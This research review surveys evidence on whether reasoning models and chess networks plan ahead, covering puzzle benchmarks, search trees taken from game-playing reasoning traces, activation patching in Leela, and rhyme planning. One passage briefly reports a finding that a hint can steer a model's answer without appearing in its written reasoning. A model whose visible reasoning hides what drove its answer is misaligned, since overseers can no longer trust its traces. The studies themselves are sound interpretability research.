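The best-known argument that reasoning models break down as problems grow is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues), which Apple researchers published in June 2025. They tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles whose size they could vary. Reasoning helped at medium sizes, but every model's accuracy eventually fell to almost zero. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although most had plenty of their token allowance left.

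One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third as a spare, moves one disc at a time and never places a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest disc to its destination, then the n − 1 on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1,

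and since M(1) = 1, this gives M(n) = 2^n − 1. Three discs take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. A player who knows this procedure never has to compare two moves. The solution gets much longer with each disc, but there is no more searching to do.

Small error rates compound over long solutions. In the Tower of Hanoi, if each move has a 99.8% chance of being right and a single error ruins the solution, the player succeeds 94% of the time with five discs, 60% with eight and 13% with ten. The score can therefore fall steeply even if how far ahead the player can look stays the same.

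In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argued that the Apple results mostly reflected the design of the tests. Each move takes about ten tokens to list, so a 64,000-token answer has room for the 12-disc solution but not the 13-disc one. He also pointed out that some outputs include a note that the model is stopping early to keep the answer short. When he asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs, several models usually succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. Programs for this puzzle are also common, so a model could reproduce a memorized one.

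Lawsen also objected that some of the River Crossing problems had no solution. In that puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The crossing is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the models scored zero for failing to solve it.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Tower of Hanoi problems with more than 12 discs and kept only River Crossing problems with fewer than six pairs. They replied that the models had failed well before either limit mattered. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi began to collapse at seven or eight discs, and with eight discs the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. A model that reached its output limit would have stopped partway through a correct list of moves, so output limits can't explain these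 errors. Including unsolvable problems was a mistake, but the models also failed on smaller problems that could be solved.

The early errors don't fit a constant error rate either. A first mistake at around move 40 suggests that about 97.5% of moves are correct, and at that rate a model would solve the five-disc puzzle, which takes 31 moves, less than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time, so its moves must have become less reliable as the number of discs grew.

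In another of the Apple experiments, the researchers put the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, and performance did not improve. They found the same with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. If the models had been failing to discover a method, the instructions should have helped. The failures are therefore good evidence that the models of early 2025 had trouble carrying out long procedures accurately, but we can't infer much from them about how well the models could look ahead.

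*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) removes almost all choice from Sokoban. Its puzzles are straight corridors with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between, so the only solution is to walk to the box and push it to the goal. GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and an open OpenAI model still became unreliable when the solution took more than about 25 moves. The researchers interpret this as a limit on planning ahead, but they trace most of the errors to miscounting the length of the corridor. Giving GPT-5-mini a classical planner helped only a little, because the model often gave the planner the wrong length. Other models don't share the 25-move limit. Corrêa and colleagues found valid plans of more than 200 steps, including one by GPT-5 with 1,729.

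### Searching among alternatives

River Crossing is a better test of search than the Tower of Hanoi. With three pairs it takes only 11 moves, but the player has to choose who crosses each time and check that nobody is left in forbidden company. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed it, although it could solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves. A solver that searched carefully wouldn't need examples to learn from, even if examples of River Crossing are rarer on the web, as Shojaee and colleagues suggest. The six people and the boat can each be on either bank, so there are at most 2^7 = 128 arrangements, many of them forbidden. A solver that kept track of the arrangements it had tried would soon find the answer. This failure is stronger evidence of poor lookahead than any of the long Tower of Hanoi results, though it concerns a model from early 2025.

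Bohnet and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on much larger problems. In their main Blocksworld tests, the model had to dig required blocks out of separate towers and build a new tower from them. It found shortest plans for some problems with over 100 required blocks, while two classical planners with a 60-second limit could not get past about 25. It also solved many of the same problems when the prompt described them as abstract graphs, with no mention of blocks or towers, although it began to fail at smaller sizes than in the Blocksworld version.

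These problems need little search if the solver sees how to divide them up. It can find the tower that holds the next block, clear everything above that block, move it into place and repeat. The reasoning summaries show Gemini doing this, and it wrote about 47 tokens for each step of the shortest plan, however large the problem was. A solver that compared many alternatives would probably have needed more reasoning per step as the problems grew. The classical planners did worse because they searched a huge number of combinations that Gemini's method avoided. Gemini's success shows that it could choose an efficient method and follow it for hundreds of steps, which is useful for planning but different from deep search.

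In a harder variant, each tower contained two required blocks, so the best way to free one could depend on what happened to the other. Gemini solved about 58% of the problems, the same as before, but the share it solved in the fewest steps fell from 21% to 10%. Its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. It apparently resorted to clearing more blocks than it had to, which is safe in Blocksworld because any misplaced block can be moved again. Many of its valid plans for the simpler problems were also longer than necessary, as the 21% figure shows, although the paper claims that its successful plans were optimal.

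Gemini 3.1 Pro's results by domain show a similar pattern. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well in domains with repetitive actions. In two of these, Gemini solved 89 of 90 problems, while the classical planner that did best overall solved 53. In Sokoban, where one push can permanently block a path and no simple procedure solves every puzzle, Gemini solved 15 of 45 problems and the planner solved 22.

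### Do language models plan?

Kambhampati's group argued in 2024 that ordinary language models answer by approximate retrieval, meaning that they put together something similar to text they have seen, and that this isn't enough for reliable planning. The group thought such models were most useful for proposing plans that a separate program then checks. Ordinary models' near-total failure on disguised problems supported the group's view, as does GPT-4.1's score of zero in the later tests. Valmeekam and colleagues already treated o1 as a different kind of system, an "approximate reasoner", so the success of reasoning models doesn't contradict what they said about earlier models.

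Corrêa and colleagues take the opposite view of the newest models and think it is becoming clear that language models can plan. Their results justify this view if planning means producing a correct sequence of actions for a new problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 problems described in meaningless strings, which a model that depended on the usual wording could not have done.

The two sides also use different standards. Kambhampati's group wants a guarantee that a plan is correct, which language models still can't provide. People can't either, yet they plan all the time. A guarantee matters a great deal when a mistake would be dangerous, but the lack of one doesn't show that a model failed to consider the consequences of its actions.

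A narrower version of the retrieval argument is harder to dismiss: a model may recall general methods instead of particular plans and apply them to new problems. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch, a well-known method that always works and requires almost no lookahead. Sokoban has no such method, and Gemini still solved 14 of the 45 disguised puzzles, almost as many as it solved with ordinary names. It can probably do some real search, but a conventional program running on one processor core still searches better.

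## Search written out in reasoning traces, and whether it decides the move

A reasoning trace can reveal more than a finished plan about how a model found the plan, because reasoning models often write out lines of play, such as a move, the opponent's block and the next threat. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned thousands of traces into search trees and tested whether the trees explained the models' moves. It concluded that the models wrote out some lookahead but chose their moves as if they had ignored it.

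They used the four-in-a-row game from van Opheusden and colleagues' research on planning in people. Players can place a piece on any empty square of the 4-by-9 board, whereas in Connect Four pieces fall to the bottom. The web probably contains much less about this game than about chess.

### From written reasoning to search trees

Chen and colleagues entered 27 models in a tournament, counting a model run at two levels of reasoning effort as two. Each pair played four games, for a total of 1,404. Before each move, a model received the rules and the position as text. The researchers could not get the full reasoning for 13 of the models, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1. They analysed 9,696 traces from the other 14, which included versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi.

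GPT-5 then read each trace and arranged the moves it found into a tree. Suppose a trace contains a possible move at square P, two possible replies by the opponent at Q and R, and another possible move at S with no replies. The tree then has P and S at depth 1, and Q and R under P at depth 2. GPT-5 had to ignore squares mentioned only to describe the board, which are common. A simple program that collected every coordinate found 18.1 per trace, while a human annotator marked only 6.3 as moves under consideration.

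To check GPT-5's trees, the annotator transcribed the trees of 140 traces by hand. GPT-5's tree matched the annotator's exactly in 75.0% of them and had the same maximum depth in 98.6%. GPT-5 found 97.3% of the annotator's moves at depth 1 but 83.7% at depth 4. It also added about as many deep moves as it missed, listing 158 moves at depth 3 or beyond compared with the annotator's 164. Missed moves therefore can't explain why the trees were so shallow.

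### Shallow trees and wide ones

The models' maximum depth averaged 1.78 plies, ranging from 1.00 to 3.48 across models. At a depth of 1.00, a model compares its own possible moves without writing down any of the opponent's replies. In the 140 hand-transcribed traces, the annotator found 800 candidate moves but only 186 replies, so at least 77% of the candidates had no written reply.

Models that wrote larger trees won more often, including within the same model family. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote larger trees and won more at high effort than at medium effort. Chen and colleagues call this causal evidence that search improves play. The effort setting did cause the improvement, since nothing else changed. But a model that reasons for longer also has more time to read the board correctly and notice threats, so the larger tree may have been only part of the reason.

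Breadth, the number of candidate first moves, tended to rise with depth. When the researchers used both to predict win rates, breadth was a clear predictor (coefficient 0.075, p = 0.0025) and depth was not (−0.015, p = 0.82). This suggests that reasoning may help in chess by letting a model compare more first moves. A model that compares eight moves instead of three can avoid more bad ones even if it never considers the opponent's reply.

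With so few models, though, the result can't rule out a benefit from depth. The p-value implies a 95% interval for the depth coefficient of very roughly −0.16 to +0.13, a range that includes values larger than the breadth coefficient. No model averaged more than 3.48 plies, so these data can't show how much a six-ply search would have helped.

### Comparing the models with people

Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated that people search four to six plies deep in this game, more than twice the models' average. The two depths were measured differently, though. The models' depth is the longest line in the written tree, which leaves out anything the network computes without writing down. The human depth comes from a program fitted to people's moves, which probably overstates how far they look ahead.

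A fair comparison would need both figures to come from the same method. Researchers could fit the human program to the language models' moves, or ask people to think aloud and extract search trees from the transcripts. Thinking aloud would probably lower the human figure, since players report searching less deeply than the program does.

Practice may also explain some of the gap. In the study by Collins and colleagues, a myopic program described first-time players better than one that searched about five plies deep. The models in the tournament had no memory of earlier games, so first-time players may be a better comparison than people who had played for several sessions.

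### Four rules for choosing from a tree

A model could write a shallow tree and still use all of it. To find out, Chen and colleagues compared four rules for predicting a model's move. All four begin with the same heuristic evaluation, adapted from the human program:

h(s) = w₀(c_own − c_opp) + Σ wᵢ(C × nᵢ,own − nᵢ,opp).

Here s is a position, c measures how close a side's pieces are to the centre, and nᵢ counts one of four patterns: two connected pieces, two unconnected pieces, three in a row and four in a row. A pattern counts only if the opponent hasn't blocked it. The weights w indicate how much each feature matters, and C indicates how much the player values its own patterns relative to the opponent's. The researchers fitted the weights and C separately for each language model. Models with a higher C won more often.

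The rules differ in how they use the tree:

- The myopic rule gives each candidate move the value V = h(s), where s is the position right after it, and ignores the rest of the tree.
- The full-tree rule is minimax, with h(s) applied where each written line ends.
- The discount rule mixes the two. At each position with written continuations, V(s) = (1 − g) × h(s) + g × (the highest or lowest V among the continuations). The weight g lies between 0 and 1.
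- The no-tree rule ignores the trace and applies h(s) to every legal move.

Each rule then converts the values into probabilities with P(m) = exp(V(m)) / Σ exp(V(k)), where the sum covers all the moves the rule compares. Moves with higher values are more likely to be chosen, but none is certain.

The discount rule is easiest to follow on the two-move tree from the opening section. Move A looked like +3 at first, but its worst reply was worth −5. Move B looked like +1, and its worst reply was worth 0. The discount rule gives

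V(A) = (1 − g) × 3 + g × (−5) = 3 − 8g,

V(B) = (1 − g) × 1 + g × 0 = 1 − g.

At g = 0 this is the myopic rule, under which A scores 3 and B scores 1, and the player chooses A with a probability of 88%. At g = 1 it is the full-tree rule, under which B scores higher and the player chooses A less than 1% of the time. The scores are equal when 3 − 8g = 1 − g, which gives g = 2/7, or about 0.29. A player with g below this value can therefore give the replies some weight and still favor A, even though A loses to one of them.

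### What the fitted rules show

The rules that used the tree predicted moves better than the no-tree rule. Some of this advantage is built into the comparison, because the researchers excluded turns in which the chosen move was missing from the tree, so the tree-based rules always had the right move among their candidates. A random guess among three candidates is right a third of the time, compared with one time in 30 for a guess among 30 empty squares. The better odds of guessing from a short list also help explain why the list of candidates improved predictions most for models that considered few moves. Chen and colleagues interpret that pattern to mean that these models decide their move mostly by deciding which moves to consider.

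The myopic and full-tree rules choose from the same list, so comparing them is fairer. The researchers compared them for 13 models, leaving out Llama 3.3 70B because it had produced fewer than 20 usable trees. The myopic rule fitted all 13 better. On turns where only one rule predicted the move, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The fitted weight, g, was near zero for every model. The full-tree rule's 512 correct predictions may be coincidences, or they may include moves on which a model did use its lookahead, since a single fitted weight can hide occasional exceptions.

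To check that the fitting could distinguish the two rules, the researchers simulated players who followed one rule or the other on the same trees. For 12 of the 13 models, the fitting identified the correct rule whichever one the simulated players followed. The exception was Kimi-K2-Instruct, which had the fewest usable turns, 211.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the myopic rule won only because the evaluation described deep positions badly. They replaced the patterns taken from the human program with counts of each side's pieces in every possible line of four squares, and estimated from the data how much each combination mattered. The myopic rule still fitted all 13 models better than the full-tree rule, and g was 0 for ten of them. For the other three it was 0.21 (GPT-OSS-120B at high effort), 0.23 (DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking) and 0.44 (GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort). They describe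 these weights as small, but a player with g = 0.44 would prefer move B in the two-move example, as would a player who looks ahead. The evidence for complete myopia is therefore weaker for these three models than for the other ten.

Neither check addresses another disadvantage of the full-tree rule. The rule scores a candidate with no written reply on the position right after the model's own move, but it scores a candidate with a written reply on the position after the opponent has added a piece, which usually looks worse. Suppose one candidate scores +3 and falls to +1 after the opponent blocks, while another scores +2 and has no written reply. A model might examine the block, conclude that it does little harm, and play the first move. It would have looked ahead, yet the full-tree rule would predict the second move and the myopic rule the first. If models mostly write out replies to the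 moves they are already likely to play, this would make their choices look more myopic than they are.

A myopic choice in this game can also be fairly good. The evaluation penalises an opponent's unblocked row of three, so a myopic player will usually block it without considering the opponent's next move. The patterns already contain much of what a beginner would have to work out.

### Deleting parts of the reasoning

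Chen and colleagues also edited the traces of three reasoning models and recorded whether the models' moves changed. Claude Opus 4.7 first labelled every paragraph with the candidate move it discussed and the depth of each imagined move. In a check on 150 paragraphs, Claude found 98.2% of the imagined moves a person had marked, and gave 97.2% of those the same depth as the person did.

The researchers then deleted some of the paragraphs, gave the edited trace back to the model as its own finished reasoning, and had it answer immediately. They always deleted the paragraphs that announced the final decision, so the model couldn't just copy it. The results for Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking were as follows.

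| Deleted, in addition to the final decision | Moves that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 2.1% |
| The largest branch for a move it had not chosen | 1.2% |
| The whole branch for the chosen move | 32.0% |
| The chosen branch, except paragraphs that mention only depth-1 moves | 4.1% |
| The same, with deeper paragraphs restored as well | 3.7% |

Across the three models, deleting the chosen branch changed 32% to 60% of moves. Restoring only its shallow paragraphs reduced this to below 5%, and restoring the deeper ones made almost no further difference to Qwen's choices. The written reasoning therefore affects the move, and the shallow paragraphs are usually enough to keep the original choice.

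The models also kept their original move in 40% to 68% of cases after the entire branch discussing it was deleted from the reasoning trace. The edited traces still contained the opening paragraphs, in which a model describes the board and looks for threats. A model may already have found its move there, or it may have recognised a good move from the position alone.

This experiment doesn't depend on the heuristic evaluation or the full-tree rule, so it is stronger evidence that deep lines have little effect on the final answer. It gives less support to the claim that they had no effect earlier in the reasoning. Suppose a model works through three plies and then writes that its candidate "looks strongest". That sentence mentions only a depth-1 move, so the researchers would restore it along with the other shallow paragraphs. The model could then answer correctly from that verdict, even if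 it had needed the deep line to reach it.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found an effect of this kind in other tasks. When a hint influenced a model's answer without appearing in the trace, its influence built up gradually in the text and persisted after they removed the hint. They recommend deleting a step and having the model write the rest of the trace again many times. If the model keeps repeating the deleted step, researchers have to keep regenerating the text until the step no longer appears before they measure the effect on the answer. For four-in-a-row, this would mean deleting a deep line where it appears and letting the model form a new verdict without it.

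Repetition within a trace can also hide the effect of a step. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing or removing a single step rarely affects whether a model can reach the right answer, because other steps contain enough of the same information. A deletion test could therefore miss the effect of a deep line if shallower paragraphs repeat its conclusion.

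A more direct test would change the result of a deep line. Researchers could insert a reply that really exists in the position and wins for the opponent, then remove any verdict written after it. A model that uses its lookahead should then abandon the move. The published experiments only removed and restored text, mostly in positions where a deep line may not have changed which move was best.

### Why a model might disregard its own lookahead

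Chen and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The network may be unable to carry values back through a search tree that is spread over a long text. Training may have taught it to respond to obvious threats instead of comparing the positions at the end of each line. Or it may have learned to give little weight to the positions it predicts, because they are often wrong.

The two-move tree gives a rough test of whether distrust would be sensible. Suppose an imagined position is right with probability r, and when it is wrong, the first estimate is the best available guess. Move A is then worth r × (−5) + (1 − r) × 3 = 3 − 8r, and B is worth 1 − r. The discount rule gives the same values, with g in place of r. A sensible player would therefore weight the replies by their reliability, and choose A only if they were right less than 29% of the time.

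By this reasoning, a weight near zero makes sense only if almost all the imagined positions are wrong. A model that updated the board correctly on 90% of plies would still have the right position after three plies 73% of the time (0.9³), so it should give those positions some weight. Its evaluations of them could also be poor, which would justify a lower weight. Nobody has measured either kind of error for these 14 models. GPT-5's results in the chess tests by Wen and colleagues suggest that some models from the same year could track a board well, but GPT-5 was not among the 14.

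If models mainly have difficulty carrying values back, a clearer record of the search should help. Traces present branches one after another, so a model has to work out which earlier paragraphs belong to the same branch and compare where each branch ended. *LinTree* (Kang, Teh and Lee, 2026) treats traces as search trees flattened into text and marks the tree structure explicitly. Adding such marks to four-in-a-row traces would test this explanation, since g should rise if the model can find the relevant positions more easily.

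Another possible remedy is to reward models for using deep lines, as Chen and colleagues suggest. Researchers have tried something similar in chess by training a model's written reasoning to match the move it chooses.

### Similar findings in other tasks

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, found a similar gap between reasoning and choice in tic-tac-toe. They used reinforcement learning to train models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, to find the best move in any position. The models succeeded in 27% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and the training, compared with at most 8% for untrained models required to use the same answer format. In some traces, the written lookahead started from a wrong description of the board, yet the model still chose an optimal move, so the lookahead is very unlikely to have been the reason for the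 choice.

Their results by number of legal moves are better evidence about search. In positions with at most two legal moves, the best model chose an optimal move 83.1% of the time, compared with 76.0% for random choice. It therefore closed only about 30% of the gap between random and perfect play, compared with about 40% in positions with five or more legal moves. A player who searched would do best when few squares were left, because there would be at most two short lines to check, but this model did slightly worse there by this measure.

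It also chose corresponding moves on rotated or mirrored boards only about 57% of the time. That is weaker evidence, because a position can have several equally good moves and a player may choose a different one each time.

Researchers have found short planning horizons outside games as well. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* examines models' internal states while they reason about a range of tasks, and reports that they mostly prepare the next small step. The method doesn't use extracted trees, so extraction errors can't explain this result. But the method measures how far ahead a model has prepared its reasoning, and a model that prepares one sentence at a time could still write out and use a line six plies long.

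*ReJump* also turns reasoning traces into trees, whose nodes are intermediate steps, and records when a model backtracks or checks its work. Researchers could use such trees to repeat the deletion experiment on mathematics problems. If deep branches affected answers in mathematics but not moves in four-in-a-row, that would suggest that models can use the results of a search but don't do so in every task.

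The models that Chen and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers could not read the reasoning traces of the leading American models of that time. Their results don't show whether GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Carbon chooses moves myopically. To repeat the experiment on a newer model, researchers would need its full reasoning trace and a way to make it answer from an edited version. Developers could do this with their own models, and outside researchers with models whose weights they can download.

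## Lookahead inside the network

In the four-in-a-row experiments, models often kept their original move after researchers deleted all the reasoning about it. Some of the choice may therefore come from computation that doesn't appear in the written reasoning. A network produces each word or move in a forward pass, which is one run of the input through its layers. Researchers can't read a forward pass like a reasoning trace, but they can measure and alter its internal numbers, called activations. They have done this most thoroughly with networks trained only to play chess.

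### Strong chess in a single pass

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network can play chess without explicit search. They used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million online games, which gave 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict these estimates. To play, the network scores each legal move and picks the one with the highest score. It doesn't explicitly search through later moves, but it learned from estimates that Stockfish made by searching many moves ahead.

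The network reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap: people resign lost games but programs play on, programs punish tactical mistakes more severely, and the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. The network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the starting positions were in its training data, so it can't have memorised the answers. In games, the network sometimes switched between winning moves without finishing, so the researchers let Stockfish choose among its top five moves when all of them were almost certain to win.

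Recognition can therefore produce very strong chess if it generalises to new positions. Search still helps, since the version of Stockfish that supplied the training estimates solved 99.8% of the puzzles and was rated about 410 points higher than the network in a tournament. But "no explicit search" describes only the software around the network. The network itself could in principle calculate a few plies ahead across its 16 layers.

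### Future moves in Leela's activations

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for lookahead in Leela Chess Zero, a program that normally combines a neural network with a search. They studied the network alone. The network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes it easier to find where it stores information about a move.

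The study used about 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker version of it does not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its activations should contain information about the rook move before it chooses the knight move, and that information should affect the choice.

Activation patching tests whether the information affects the choice. The researchers run the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered board, such as one with a piece removed, where the original solution works less well. They then rerun the original puzzle, but replace the activations for one square at one layer with those from the altered board. If the network becomes much less likely to choose the right move, its choice depended on something in the replaced activations.

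The square where a piece lands on the third ply, h4 in the example, was unusually important. Replacing its activations in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, which would take a move from a probability of 50% to 13%. For each puzzle, the researchers also recorded the largest effect from any of 61 other squares. These largest effects averaged 0.55, which would take a move from 50% to 37%.

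Jenner and colleagues also found that one attention head, a part of the network that passes information between squares, often carried this information from the landing square of the third ply back to that of the first. Cutting this single connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

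Researchers can test what information a network's activations contain by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from the activations alone. A probe trained on Leela's activations predicted the player's move on the third ply with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so this result alone would be weak evidence of lookahead. Together with the patching results, it is good evidence that Leela represents a move two plies after the one it is choosing, and that the choice depends on it.

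However, the puzzles are not typical of chess. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because the player has sacrificed a piece there. The figure was 47% before the researchers selected the puzzles. Their results were weaker when the squares differed. They also followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they did not test whether Leela compares several lines, as a search would.

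### Lookahead or a stored pattern

A critic of the study argued that these results are also consistent with a network that recognises patterns spanning several moves. For example, Leela might have learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 works when a rook can then reach h4. The activations for h4 would then affect its output, and a probe could decode the rook move from them, even though Leela had not computed what follows the sacrifice.

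To test this, the critic gave Leela 1,895 composed chess problems with only one winning move. Such problems are usually unlike ordinary games, and their solutions are hard to guess. Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half. If it had found these moves by looking ahead to checkmate, it should have done worse on longer mates, but it solved them more often. Its estimate of White's winning chances should also have jumped when it found a mate, but the estimate stayed near 40% for the mates it solved, whatever their length, compared with about 30% for those it missed.

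One of the researchers replied that many of these problems were probably too hard for Leela, which got the first move right because it looked natural. The original study had tried to exclude such cases by discarding puzzles that the weaker network could solve. The researcher also agreed that lookahead may account for only a small part of Leela's strength. The composed problems are good evidence that Leela can choose a winning move without calculating how it wins, but they don't explain why the landing square of a future move mattered so much in the other puzzles.

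Later work has found evidence for both readings. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the landing square of the fifth ply also affected Leela's choice in most types of longer puzzle, and that a probe could still recover a little information about the seventh. The same attention head carried information back from both the third and fifth plies, and seemed to respond to the same arrangement of squares wherever it occurred in the line. A mechanism that works at several depths looks more like a procedure than a list of stored combinations. But one head mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate and another in lines that didn't, and some types of puzzle didn't depend strongly on any single head.

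Cruz also tested 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good lines. Disrupting the third ply of one line often made Leela more likely to start the other, as we would expect if it compares the two lines. But Cruz says that these methods cannot determine whether Leela is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

Patching can show that a network represents a particular future move and uses it, but not that a general search procedure produced that representation, because a large enough store of multi-move patterns could produce it too. To show a general procedure, researchers would have to work out how the network generates moves, updates the board and compares the results. The test from the opening section, which keeps one type of combination out of training, would also help, but nobody has done either for Leela.

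Even when the lookahead mechanism works, it doesn't always determine Leela's move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted Leela's activations after each layer into a choice of move. Using the same selection criteria as Jenner and colleagues, they found 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved and another 8,648 in which an earlier layer had the right move but the final output did not. The signs of lookahead were also present in the second group, where a probe predicted the third ply with up to 79% accuracy. Most of the solutions in this group involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead.

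When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations so that Leela responded less to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. They conclude that a learned preference for safe play had overridden the lookahead. However, with the same change, Leela solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had previously solved in a general set. Puzzle solutions often involve sacrifices, so bolder play may have helped even if Leela had not already found the answer.

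### Unfamiliar boards

A general search procedure should keep working on boards unlike those in the training data. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter network to copy Stockfish's preferred moves. Before training, they removed every position whose set of pieces can arise only through pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens. They then tested the network on those positions and on stranger ones.

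| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 4 rooks and 15 knights against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network nearly always made legal moves, even when a piece was pinned and so couldn't move without exposing its own king to capture. Among the puzzles with promoted pieces, 342 had a pinned piece on the board, and the network moved a pinned piece illegally in only 4 of these.

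The model agreed with Stockfish much less often on unfamiliar boards, but the lower agreement rate exaggerates the decline in its play. At the start of a game, many moves are about equally good, so a strong player could easily choose a different move than Stockfish's. With several rooks and knights against a lone king, most moves probably keep a winning position.

Full games are a better measure of strategy. The researchers played the network against five weakened versions of Stockfish. In ordinary chess it came third of the six players, rated 214 points above the second-weakest version. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, it came fifth, 24 points below the same opponent. By the Elo formula, its expected score against that opponent fell from about 77% to 47%. The network seems to depend more on familiar positions than a program that searches, which can work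 out consequences from any starting position. But on Lichess its ratings in the two games were almost the same, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that its opponents there also rely on memorised openings, which don't help in Chess960.

The network came last in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. This is a less fair test of lookahead, because the network got no indication that Black's goal had changed. But the changed goal can't fully explain the result, since the network won more often as Black (76 of 250 games) than as White (31 of 250), whose goal is still checkmate. *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, a 2026 conference paper on these tests, concludes that the network follows rules reliably but has more limited strategic reasoning, and that programs with explicit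 search still play better.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Leela was trained only on chess, so results from it may not apply to language models. In language models, researchers have mostly studied simpler tasks in which a later word constrains earlier ones.

In 2025 Anthropic researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before it wrote the second line, its activations contained signals for "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the signal for "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The signal had therefore affected the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme. The researchers found signals for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated.

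In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model plans only if an internal signal causes a later word and also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it. They point out that a model writing 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable future output but no need to plan, so being able to predict a later word from the activations isn't enough to show planning.

One study tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". Only the largest model reliably wrote "an" when it was needed. Switching off the signals for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made models that had failed more likely to write it. The models planned less when writing rhyming couplets. In the larger ones, altering the activations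 at the end of the first line could change the rhyme, but the words before the new rhyme fit it no better than the original words had.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found planning more widely, in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They altered the activations at the end of the first line to favour a different rhyme. One model originally followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

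They also removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model supply that word again. Every model chose the original rhyme more often than chance. The subject matter could explain some of this, since a model completing a poem about the evening may choose "night" or "light" without having planned the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen's test was harder because the new line had to suit the new rhyme better than the old line did, which may explain why they found less planning in couplets.

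*Where's the Plan?* (2026) also found that, among the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models tested, only the largest in each family had clearly more information about the coming rhyme at the line break than at the first word after it. This result comes from probes, which show where the information is but not whether the model uses it.

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that a model learns separate planning mechanisms for different tasks. If this is also true of larger models, it is evidence against the idea that mathematics and games use the same internal planning process.

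### How many steps fit in one pass

Choosing a rhyme doesn't require following a long chain of consequences. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how long a chain language models can follow in one forward pass. The model gets a shuffled list of links that form several branches from a starting point. If the branches are S–A–B–C and S–D–E–F and the target is F, the model has to name the first point after S on the way to F, which requires tracing F back to E and E back to D. The branches have the same shape, so a model that doesn't follow the links can only guess.

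A tiny network trained from scratch learned to solve problems with branches three steps long. After training on the task, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps. GPT-5.4 reached seven with worked examples in the prompt and its reasoning switched off. Larger models could handle many more branches, but not much longer ones. These lengths are generous, because a model passed at a given length if it did detectably better than guessing with at least one number of branches.

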